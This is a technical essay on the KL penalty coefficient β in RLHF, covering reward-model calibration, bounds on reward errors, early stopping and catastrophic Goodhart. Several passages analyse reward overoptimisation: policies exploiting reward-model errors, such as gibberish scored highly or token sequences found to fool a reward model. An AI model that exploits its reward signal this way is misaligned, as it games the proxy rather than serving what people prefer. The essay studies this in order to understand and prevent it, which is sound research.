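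*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also finds that a finite amount of trust in an imperfect reward works best. It analyses a simplified model that uses a reward to select among sampled answers at some temperature. With 50 samples, error was lowest at an intermediate temperature, because higher temperatures made too little use of the reward and lower ones amplified its mismatch with the true reward.

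Independent normal noise can't fully explain the reward model's errors, though. Under that assumption, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. But Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and they attribute this mostly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. The shrinkage formula doesn't account for errors of that kind.

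### How much of the claim is true by definition

The claim that β has a minor effect owes a good deal to notation. Xiao and colleagues define the reward model's preference for answer 1 as

exp(r₁/β) / (exp(r₁/β) + exp(r₂/β))

This definition already contains β. The trained model's log-odds are then the reference model's plus the reward model's, and β appears nowhere else, so it can't cause a mismatch between the trained model and the reward model. At β = 0.1, a reward model that had learned the 70% preference exactly would count as preferring coffee 99.98% of the time, and a language model that gave tea once in 4,800 answers would match it perfectly.

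The experiments by Xiao and colleagues have the same problem. They score each trained model by its preference matching divergence, which is the KL divergence between its preferences over pairs of answers and the reward model's. They calculate the reward model's preferences from reward/β, so changing β from 1 to 0.1 changes the target as well as the trained model. The calculation doesn't use human choices, so a low score can't show which β brings the reward closer to what people prefer.

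They justify the practice by saying that reward/β can be considered a better approximation of the true reward than the raw reward is. That may hold for some β, but it can't hold equally for the three values they tried (0.1, 0.5 and 1), since reward margins are ten times larger at β = 0.1 than at β = 1. And if the right value was 0.1, their warning that β = 0.1 turns a 70% preference into near-unanimity doesn't apply to the reward models they trained. Fitting a calibration slope to held-out human choices would show which value is right.

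### Overfitting points to a β above one

According to the appendix, the fault that β might correct is overfitting, which tends to inflate the reward's scale. For one labelled pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), where σ is the logistic function and d is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 1, which is negative for every finite d, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. Margins are normally limited because labellers sometimes choose differently on the same or similar pairs. If the model memorises individual pairs, this disagreement no longer limits the margins, and they can keep growing.

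*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the outcome as preference probabilities that converge to 1 and adds a term to the training loss to limit the growth of margins.

If margins are inflated, c is above 1, so the corrective β is also above 1, far higher than the published values of 0.02 to 0.1. For β = 0.05 to be the right correction, learned margins would have to be a twentieth of their true size. The reward model would then assign a probability of 51% to a true 70% preference and 56% to a true 99% preference, which would mean it was badly underfitted. If Xiao and colleagues are right that reward models overfit, their argument implies that developers have been setting β at least ten times too low for calibration.

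A low β can be a sensible correction when the reward isn't in log-odds. Peng and colleagues' reward model gives scores between 1 and 4. On one benchmark, the scores differed by more than 0.2 in about half of all pairs, and the model ranked 87% of those pairs correctly, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.9. Its calibrated β is therefore probably well below 1. Rescaling a reward to variance 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, can also make the calibrated β small. But their β of 0.03 would be a correction only if an accurate reward had a standard deviation of about 33 log-odds before rescaling, which is not credible. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards without rescaling them, so a change of units can't explain their low values.

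### What measurements of reward models show

Few people have measured c for a reward model. The clearest evidence comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which plotted how often reward models picked the preferred answer against the difference in score, and compared the result with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very well, so their c was close to 1. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, so their c was a little below 1. On these figures, β should be about 1, and there is no large error in the reward's scale to correct.

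*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) added noise to the labels of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and found that the calibration error of a reward model built on Llama-2-7B-chat fell as the noise increased. Flipped labels limit how large margins can usefully grow. If 20% of labels are wrong, even a unanimous preference appears as 80% in the data, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39. Since the noise shrinks margins, the improved calibration suggests that they were too large without it.

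Recent papers mostly report ECE, and the numbers vary widely:

- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives 26.7% for an untrained baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, on the benchmark RewardBench. Its two trained reward models reach 10.6% and 5.2%, after it groups answers into bad, normal and good.
- Peng and colleagues give 2.8% for their own model and 8.8% for ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, on a different benchmark.

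None of these figures converts into a value of β. ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it doesn't show whether β should go up or down. The benchmarks record which answer is better but not what share of people prefer it. A reward model can be well calibrated about its chance of picking the correct answer to an arithmetic problem and still be quite wrong about how many people prefer each answer on a matter of taste.

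Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined reward models on RewardBench2, where each prompt has four candidate answers. They converted the models' scores into probabilities that each candidate was the best. More accurate models were generally, but not always, better calibrated. The relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions, perhaps because one small slip in those tasks makes the whole answer wrong.

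### Errors that differ between prompts

A single β can correct the reward's scale only if the scale is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose a reward model's margins are four times too large for questions about recipes and accurate for questions about travel. If people prefer one of two answers 70% of the time and the reference model gives both equal probability, β = 4 produces the correct 70% on recipes but 55% on travel. β = 2 produces 84% on recipes and 60% on travel. A regression that pooled both topics would return a slope in between and could look acceptable, because one topic's overconfidence would offset the other's underconfidence.

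The ECE figures from Peng and colleagues suggest how much error remains after the scale is corrected. They used Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset, on half of the pairs and measured calibration on the other half. If they treated ArmoRM the same way, as the comparison implies, its 8.8% is the error that remained after fitting both the best slope and an offset, which β cannot adjust.

*InfAlign* (2024) looked directly for differences between prompts. It used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 answers from the reference model to each of 10 prompts, then plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the scores departed from the straight line that the paper treats as perfect calibration, by amounts that varied with the prompt. A reward could match people's log-odds exactly and still depart from that line, so the test doesn't measure agreement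 with human choice rates. It shows that the spread of scores varies between prompts. It doesn't show whether people's preferences vary in the same way, in which case nothing would need correcting.

The right factor may also change during training. A developer would normally fit the slope on answers from the reference model, but RLHF moves the language model towards answers that score higher. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* restricted its comparisons to pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and the reward model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Some of that drop would be expected even with a perfect reward model, because two very good answers are harder to tell apart. But these comparisons matter most late in training, and the paper describes the scores as trustworthy only within the range it had checked.

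### One coefficient with two jobs

Even if a developer has measured c = 4 and knows that it holds for every prompt, setting β to 4 may not be a good idea, because β is also the weight on staying close to the reference model. At β = c, the reference model's log-odds count as much as people's do. A developer with a lopsided reference model might accept some exaggeration of people's preferences and set β below 4. One who worries about strange text that fools the reward model might set it above 4.

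Dividing the reward by 4 before training and then choosing β separately doesn't help, because only the ratio of the reward's scale to β affects the optimal policy. Lowering β afterwards to weaken the reference model's influence undoes the calibration.

Slocum and colleagues' proposal to weight entropy and the reference term separately solves this problem. If the entropy weight is c and the reference weight is b, the trained model's log-odds equal the human log-odds plus b/c times the reference model's log-odds.

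### Repairing the reward instead

Changes to the reward itself can go beyond what β does, provided they do more than multiply every margin by the same number.

One option is to train the reward model on soft labels, which give a target probability that the chosen answer won, such as 0.8, where ordinary training treats the win as certain. The loss is then lowest at a finite margin, log(0.8/0.2) or 1.39, instead of at infinity. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of assigning the same average softness to about 100,000 training pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, margins on new pairs shrank by 10% when each pair kept its own target, by 17% when all pairs from a source shared one target, and by 18% when the targets were shuffled. Accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point in each case. Two reward models that score the same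 on an accuracy benchmark can therefore need noticeably different values of β.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether soft labels do more than rescale the reward. They edited answers, for example by changing the length or formatting, and measured how much the score changed. With APLOT, a training objective that adapts the required margin to each pair, shared soft targets reduced these changes more than a rescaling that shrank ordinary margins by the same amount. So the labels had changed what the reward responded to as well as its scale.

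*InfAlign*'s version of calibration suggests a more drastic transformation, which replaces an answer's reward with its rank among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, scaled from 0 to 1. This makes β comparable across prompts and reward models, but it makes preference matching worse because it discards the strength of people's preferences. If people prefer the best answer to the worst by 51 to 49 on one prompt and by 99 to 1 on another, the reward gap becomes roughly 1 on both.

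Other methods bring in new evidence about people:

- *CHARM* (2025) uses results from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. It corrects a reward model that overrates the answers of particular language models. Calibration used only two such models, but agreement with human preferences also improved for models outside that pair.
- *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automatic judges to predict the whole distribution of human judgements, treating disagreement as something to learn instead of noise around one correct label. Of these methods, it aims most directly at the true reward as preference matching defines it.

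*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also proposes calibrating reward models or the way training calculates their scores, but its goal is to reduce the unwarranted confidence that RLHF-trained models express in their answers. That expressed confidence is separate from how often the models give each answer.

There is little evidence that better calibration produces a better language model. Thies and colleagues leave the effect on fine-tuning to future work. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their well-calibrated reward, and its average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when trained with ArmoRM. However, they used the reward only to pick the best and worst of eight sampled answers to each prompt. That step depends only on the ranking, so they would have picked the same answers if every margin had been four times as large.

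## The view that the penalty protects against reward errors

Many developers treat β as protection against errors in the reward model. The reward model is least reliable on answers unlike the reference model's, so a stronger penalty limits the harm from reward errors by keeping the trained model away from such answers. This was one of the reasons Ziegler and colleagues used a penalty.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, explain why the scores go wrong there. Labelers see only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and of the possible answers to each one. Many reward functions fit their judgements perfectly, and almost all of these differ from the true reward on everything else. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites a study by Gleave and Irving that found reward models unreliable on data unlike their training data.

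### How far a bounded error can move the model

If the learned reward is never wrong by more than δ on any answer, the difference between two answers' rewards is wrong by at most 2δ, since one reward could be δ too high and the other δ too low. Let the ideal model be the optimal policy for the true reward with the same β and the same reference model. The reference model contributes the same log-odds to the trained model and the ideal model, so their log-odds on any pair of answers differ by at most 2δ/β.

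A shift in log-odds changes the probability most when it is centred on zero, where the logistic function σ is steepest. The worst case therefore runs from −δ/β to δ/β, and the probability changes by

σ(δ/β) − σ(−δ/β) = tanh(δ/(2β))

The table gives both limits for δ = 0.1.

| β | Largest difference in log-odds | Largest difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 points |
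| 0.1 | 2 | 46 points |
| 0.05 | 4 | 76 points |
| 0.02 | 10 | 99 points |

An error of 0.1 is small, since a reward model this accurate would estimate an evenly split preference at between 45% and 55%. But suppose people slightly prefer tea to coffee, with a true margin of 0.1, and the reward model favours coffee by the same margin. With an even reference model and β = 1, the ideal model outputs "coffee" 47.5% of the time and the trained model 52.5%. At β = 0.1, the figures are 27% and 73%.

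The same limit applies to groups of answers, such as all texts that recommend coffee. The error multiplies each answer's weight by a factor between exp(−δ/β) and exp(δ/β), so it can change the odds of one group against all other answers by at most a factor of exp(2δ/β).

The bound does not limit how far either model can be from what people prefer. As β grows, the trained model and the ideal model both approach the reference model, so they agree more closely however good or bad the reference model is.

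A large change in probability can also reduce average true reward very little. In the tea example at β = 0.1, the trained model loses 0.46 × 0.1, or about 0.05, in average true reward. Even with no penalty, an error of at most δ in the learned reward lowers average true reward by at most 2δ, because the answer with the highest learned reward can be at most 2δ worse than the best one. Protection against small errors therefore matters little to a developer who cares only about average quality, but much more to one who wants the model to reflect how people's preferences are divided.

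### Large errors on rare answers

The argument that the penalty protects against reward errors is much stronger when the reward model is right about almost every answer and very wrong about a few. Suppose the reference model writes gibberish once in a million answers. Sensible answers all have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. Gibberish has a true reward of −3, but the reward model gives it +2. The optimal policy's odds of writing gibberish are then 10⁻⁶ × exp(2/β).

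| β | Share of gibberish | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | −0.00002 |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | −0.06 |
| 0.15 | 38% | −1.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | −2.99 |

Gibberish becomes the majority when 2/β exceeds log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, which happens when β is below about 0.145. More generally, a group of answers with a small reference probability p becomes the majority once its reward advantage exceeds roughly β × log(1/p). The penalty protects only against errors with an upper limit, since heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can exceed this threshold at any β.

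Testing the reward model on the reference model's answers would almost certainly miss the problem, because the average error on those answers is five millionths and a sample of a thousand would probably contain no gibberish. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee a good trained model. In this example, the same reward model leads to a nearly perfect policy at β = 1 and a useless one at β = 0.1.

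More data of the same kind may not help either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly. With unlimited labels, it becomes the best available approximation on the answers that people labelled. But the language model's answers change during training, and a different approximation would generally be best for the new ones. RLHF may therefore miss the optimal policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited reinforcement learning. A high β keeps the new answers similar to the labelled ones, so the reward model's approximation suits them better.

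### The performance gap in *RLHF Deciphered*

Chaudhari and colleagues try to quantify the harm. They assume that the reward model is exact for every prompt in its training data, so that all the loss comes from new prompts. They then put the optimal-policy formula into the average true reward, once with the true reward r* and once with the learned reward r, and subtract. Their result is that the gap between the two policies is proportional to

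Σ d(x) · ρ(y) · |(exp(r*(y)/β) − exp(r(y)/β)) · r*(y)|

where d(x) is the frequency of prompt x and the sum runs over new prompts and all their answers. The gap grows with the reward error, and the error counts for more on answers that the reference model often gives. Because β divides the reward inside the exponential, they conclude that raising it mitigates the damage. They also note the cost, which is that a high β holds even a policy trained on the true reward close to the reference model, and so lowers its performance.

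The formula doesn't estimate the size of the gap well, because the derivation drops the normalising constant Z, which differs between the two policies. Adding 1 to every learned reward would make the expression larger without changing the policy. If the true reward of an answer is 1 and the learned reward is 1.5, the difference between the exponentials is 1.8 at β = 1 and about 3.2 million at β = 0.1. The real loss can't exceed the difference between the best and worst true rewards.

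Once the normalizing constant Z is included, raising β does not always reduce the effect of a reward error. Suppose the true margin for coffee is 0.847, the learned margin is 1.5, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. At β = 0.1, the ideal and trained policies both say coffee more than 99.9% of the time, so the error hardly matters. At β = 1, the ideal policy says it 70% of the time and the trained policy 82%, so raising β has widened the gap. Raising β does reliably help against errors like the gibberish one, which change the most likely answer when β is low.

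The assumption about familiar prompts also overestimates the reward model. Labelers usually judge only a few answers to each prompt, and gibberish is as dangerous on familiar prompts as on new ones. A diagram in the same paper shows this second kind of failure, but the formula leaves it out.

### The reference model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the optimal policy as the result of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior (the belief before any evidence), exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior (the belief after the evidence). Maximising the penalised objective is therefore a form of variational inference, a standard statistical technique that involves searching for the model closest to the posterior.

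In this reading, β sets how much the reward model's score counts as evidence. A true margin of 0.847 multiplies the odds by 2.33 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 2.33¹⁰, as if ten independent reward models had given the same score, but there is only one, and repeating its score adds no information. At β = 0.05 and β = 0.02, the values Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used, the same score counts twenty and fifty times. Anyone who doubts the reward model should instead give its score less weight by setting β above 1.

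The prior can also supply information that the reward model lacks. The reference model rarely writes gibberish, so a high score for text it almost never writes is more likely to be a mistake. This helps only where rarity is a sign of poor quality, and an excellent but unusual proof may be as rare as gibberish.

Korbak and colleagues want the penalty because it keeps a language model's output fluent and varied, not because it protects against reward errors. They object that plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, which they say would be wrong even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They take the reward model as given, though they concede in their limitations section that it is always a proxy which training can exploit. Their framework separates two easily confused failures: choosing the wrong posterior and failing to reach the chosen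 one. Reward errors and a badly chosen β both cause the first.

Bayes' rule also doesn't determine β. In ordinary inference, the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose, which fixes its weight, but here the developer chooses the weight by setting β. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls exp(reward/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the optimal policy a generalised posterior. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

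### The penalty as an imaginary adversary

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, connect the penalty to reward errors directly. They show that maximising the penalised objective is the same as maximising the worst-case average reward against an opponent who may alter the rewards within limits. They write the penalty's weight as 1/β. With β as the weight itself, and for a single answer to a single prompt, their result is

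expected reward − β · KL(π‖ρ) = the minimum over Δ of the expected value of r − Δ

where Δ(y) is the amount the opponent takes off the reward of answer y, and the opponent must satisfy

Σ ρ(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

For any Δ, the average under π of Δ/β − log(π/ρ) equals the average under π of log(ρ · exp(Δ/β)/π). The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so this is at most log Σ ρ(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β), which the constraint keeps at or below zero. The opponent can therefore lower the expected reward by at most β · KL(π‖ρ). Choosing Δ(y) = β · log(π(y)/ρ(y)) lowers it by exactly that much, and this choice meets the constraint because the probabilities π(y) sum to 1.

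This worst case lowers the reward of every answer that training has made more common and raises the others. In the coffee example at β = 1, it lowers coffee's reward by 0.336 and raises tea's by 0.511. Together these changes cancel the learned margin of 0.847, so the two drinks have equal rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst case always equalizes rewards at the optimum, so changing the policy's mix of answers would not increase its expected reward.

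A trained policy's average reward, under any altered reward in the permitted set, is therefore at least the value of the penalised objective. A larger β permits bigger alterations, so the guarantee covers more errors, but the guaranteed average is lower. If tea has a reward of 0 and coffee 0.847, the guaranteed average is 0.51 at β = 1 and 0.78 at β = 0.1. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small grid world, where an agent collected a reward and avoided water. The agent with the strongest penalty withstood the strongest opponent but had the lowest objective value.

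However, the opponent can't lower one reward without raising another, because lowering one alone would push the sum above 1. The permitted errors therefore exclude the kind that developers worry about, where the reward model overrates gibberish and is right about everything else.

A small adjustment brings it in. Take 5 off the score for gibberish, to correct the error, and add a constant k to every answer. The constraint holds if

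k = β · log(1 + p · (exp(5/β) − 1))

where p is the one-in-a-million reference probability. Removing the constant again gives a guarantee on the true reward, which is the objective's value minus k. At β = 1, k is about 0.00015, so the error barely weakens the guarantee. At β = 0.1, k is 3.62 and the objective is worth 0.62, so the guaranteed average is −3.00. The actual average there is −2.99, which means that the guarantee is almost exact, and worthless.

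### Signal and error shrink together

None of this makes the reward more accurate. A learned margin is the true margin plus an error, so the trained model's log-odds are

log-odds of the reference model + (true margin)/β + error/β

Doubling β halves the contributions of both the true margin and the error, so their ratio is the same at every β. If the true margin for coffee is 0.847 and the error is −1.2, the learned margin is −0.353, which favours tea. With an even reference model, the trained model outputs coffee 41% of the time at β = 1 and 48% at β = 4. No value of β raises this share above 50%, although 70% of people prefer coffee.

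A larger β is still better on average when the errors are random, but it can't correct a margin that the noise has reversed.

The protection comes entirely from the reference model's log-odds, the one term that β does not change. It worked against gibberish because the reference model correctly made gibberish a million times less likely. If the reference model is biased, a high β gives that bias more weight in the trained model. The penalty also suppresses good answers that the reference model rarely gives. An excellent answer with a reference probability of one in a million and an accurate reward advantage of 2 gets the same probabilities as gibberish did in the table, so at β = 1 the trained model almost never gives it.

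### Coverage and stronger penalties

Theorists study this problem through coverage, or how well the reference model's answers represent another policy's answers. People label the reference model's answers, so when coverage is poor, the labels provide little evidence about the other policy's answers. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes two versions. Global coverage requires a finite limit on π(y)/ρ(y), the ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference model, that holds for every possible policy. A model like OPT-1.3B has about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, and the limit would have to be at least that large. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model, and a KL penalty tends to keep the trained model among them.

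The local condition is weaker, but it may not be weak enough, because the KL divergence is an average and can be small even when some probability ratios are very large. A model that writes gibberish 5% of the time, when the reference model does so once in a million, writes it 50,000 times as often but has a KL divergence of only 0.49 nats. That is less than the 0.69 nats of a model that never says tea.

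In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) give a more hopeful result for a learner that has several reward models of unknown quality and keeps collecting human labels. They prove that a policy whose penalised objective is close to the best possible also covers the optimal policy well, so data from it are useful for finding the optimum. This guarantee fails without a penalty, because a policy that always gives the second-best answer may score almost perfectly and still never produce the best one.

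How close the objective must be to its maximum depends heavily on β. If rewards range from 0 to 2 and β = 1, the bound guarantees a coverage coefficient (the average of the probability ratio, where 1 is perfect) of at most 2 when the objective is within about 0.017 of its maximum. At β = 0.1, the same guarantee requires the objective to be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The theorem still holds, but no training run could get close enough to use it.

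Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that the KL penalty is too weak, and cite Gao and colleagues' experiments in support. They add a χ² penalty, which grows with the ratio π(y)/ρ(y), whereas the KL penalty grows only with the ratio's logarithm. If rewards span a range of R, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of up to exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone, but only about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. In the gibberish example at β = 0.1, gibberish would make up about 0.0018% of answers under the combined penalty, compared with 99.8% under the KL penalty alone.

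χPO changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. χPO can provably compete with any policy that the labelled data cover well, however badly the data cover others. In one constructed case, no β lets DPO match χPO, because at every value DPO either exploits reward errors or stays too close to the reference model.

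The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that a guarantee of this kind is impossible when no single score per answer can reproduce those preferences. The stronger penalty also suppresses rare good answers even more than the KL penalty does. It still needs a coefficient, whose best value depends on the coverage and true reward of policies that nobody has measured. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the coefficient from data.

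## The view that the penalty mostly acts like stopping early

RLHF starts from the reference model and gradually moves away from it. A developer can keep the trained model close to the reference by adding a KL penalty or by training for less time. Sceptics of the penalty coefficient β suspect that the two methods have much the same effect. Their best evidence is an experiment that Gao and colleagues ran in 2022.

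### The gold reward experiment

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model in place of human judges, because paying people to measure true quality repeatedly during every run would be very expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models to increase a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

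They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For PPO, this law fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve. (The paper writes b as β, which is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) The gold score starts at zero by definition, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). The second distance is e times the first, so a run has lost everything it gained when its KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

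Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a. Because the KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on a/b, a modest improvement in the reward model can change it a lot. If a/b were 3, the peak would be at about 55 nats, and cutting b by a fifth would move it to about 245. A stopping point that suits one reward model may therefore be much too early or too late for another. The size of the language model hardly affected the peak's position, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

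Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy of the same size, using several values of β. Without a penalty, the KL divergence kept rising, roughly with the square of the number of steps. With the larger penalties, it levelled off. But at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A penalised run settled at a gold score that an unpenalised run had reached on its way to higher KL divergence, so the researchers describe the penalty's effect on the gold score as equivalent to early stopping.

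The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which left a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores. For this reason the team set β to zero in all their other experiments.

Theory predicts the higher learned reward, because the policy that maximises learned reward minus β times the KL divergence has the highest average learned reward of any policy at the same KL divergence. Theory doesn't predict whether the extra reward comes from better answers, and in this experiment it didn't. A developer who compared runs by learned reward at equal KL divergence would have picked the penalised run without getting better answers.

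### Why training time can stand in for β

The formula for the optimal policy suggests why stopping early and penalising can be so alike. Suppose there is no penalty for leaving the reference model, but each update maximises

expected reward − (1/η) · KL(new model‖current model)

where η controls the size of the update. This is the RLHF objective with the current model in place of the reference model, so the best new model multiplies each current probability by exp(η · reward) and rescales. After T such updates, the model is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(ηT · reward) and rescaled. That is exactly the optimal policy for β = 1/(ηT).

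With η = 0.1 and an even reference model, ten updates on the accurate coffee reward produce the 70% that people want, as β = 1 would. A hundred updates produce 99.98%, as β = 0.1 would. Training time then plays the same role as 1/β. Stopping early also has all the faults of the penalty, including the bias from an uneven reference model.

Adding an explicit penalty to such a run barely changes its early part. With β = 0.05 and the same η, the log-odds after ten updates have moved 97% as far as they would without a penalty. The run takes about 140 updates to get halfway to the optimum for β = 0.05. So a short run with a small published β may be almost the same as one without a penalty.

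Under the idealised update, penalised and unpenalised runs would have equal proxy scores at equal distances, but Gao and colleagues found that they didn't with real PPO. Some of the movement in their unpenalised runs must have failed to increase the learned reward.

### How far the result reaches

Gao and colleagues warn that their finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. They add that PPO already discourages large moves away from a recent version of the model, which makes the distance from the starting model grow much more slowly. They don't know why this indirect restraint seems to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty. Because PPO's restraint was present even in the runs with β = 0, the experiment compares PPO alone with PPO plus a KL penalty.

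KL divergence also doesn't determine the gold score across different methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 nats when n is 1,000. PPO used far more KL divergence for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues add that a well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence.

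The experiment also measured average gold reward, which is a poor guide to preference probabilities. Suppose the gold model scores coffee and tea equally and the reference model chooses each half the time. A model that says coffee 90% of the time and one that says tea 90% of the time then have the same KL divergence, 0.37 nats, and the same average gold score. So although β made no difference to the average at a given KL divergence, it could still have affected which answers remained likely.

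### Rewards with heavy tails

The penalty can also fail for a reason unrelated to PPO. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance that an answer from the reference policy scores above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if such a reward has a finite mean, then for any chosen reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average learned reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit.

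In their proof, they build the policy by picking a high score t and raising the total probability of answers above it to c/t, for some constant c. Each of those answers scores more than t, so together they add at least c to the average score. As t grows, the policy changes a smaller share of its answers, and the KL divergence falls towards zero.

For example, let the chance of a score above x be 1/x³, for x of at least 1, and let c be 10.

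| Score t | Chance of exceeding t, reference model | Chance after training | Gain in average learned reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | about 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

With a normally distributed reward of variance 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 0.2.

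If the heavy tail comes entirely from reward errors and the true reward is light-tailed, true quality can't improve much at such small distances. Kwa and colleagues show that the average learned reward can then go to infinity while the average true reward ends up no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The result holds for every positive β, whether or not the errors are independent of quality. The normalising constant Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

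These policies aren't the only ones that score well, so the theorem doesn't prove that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the learned reward and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true quality might still improve. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence or holding it near a target with a controller, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because any extra learned reward then has to come from exploiting the reward model more severely at the same divergence. Stopping a run at a chosen KL divergence would presumably have the same weakness.

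If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, so there would be no overoptimisation.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Scores for random tokens looked normal on the smaller model and were ambiguous on the larger. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

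If open reward models are light-tailed, something else has to explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the true reward is normal with variance 1, and the reward model makes errors, with variance 4, only on answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Those errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so the true reward can't rise above 1 however hard one selects. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the formula gives 1.)

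### When every label agrees

A small dataset is enough to cause another failure. If everyone in it prefers coffee to tea, the Bradley-Terry formula can match that 100% preference only by making coffee's reward infinitely higher than tea's. The gap is still infinite after dividing by β, so the optimal policy never says tea. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, conclude that the penalty gets weaker as preferences approach unanimity and has no effect when they reach it. The bounded-error guarantee doesn't apply here because the error is infinite.

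A small sample of preference labels is often unanimous, even though people's preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer coffee, three independent labels will all favour coffee 51% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair, and a pair with one label is always unanimous.

RLHF mostly escapes this problem because reward models don't fit unanimous labels perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial because it keeps the margins finite, which lets the KL penalty work. They also mention stopping early as a safeguard. Their argument is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' worry that reward models overfit. A learned margin of 5 for a 70% preference is much too large to be accurate, but it is still far below the infinite margin that would minimise the loss on unanimous labels.

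Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with a bounded reward, the chance that people prefer an answer to one drawn at random from the answers under comparison. If those answers are half coffee and half tea, and everyone prefers coffee, coffee's reward is 0.5 higher than tea's. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy then says coffee 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so β affects the policy again.

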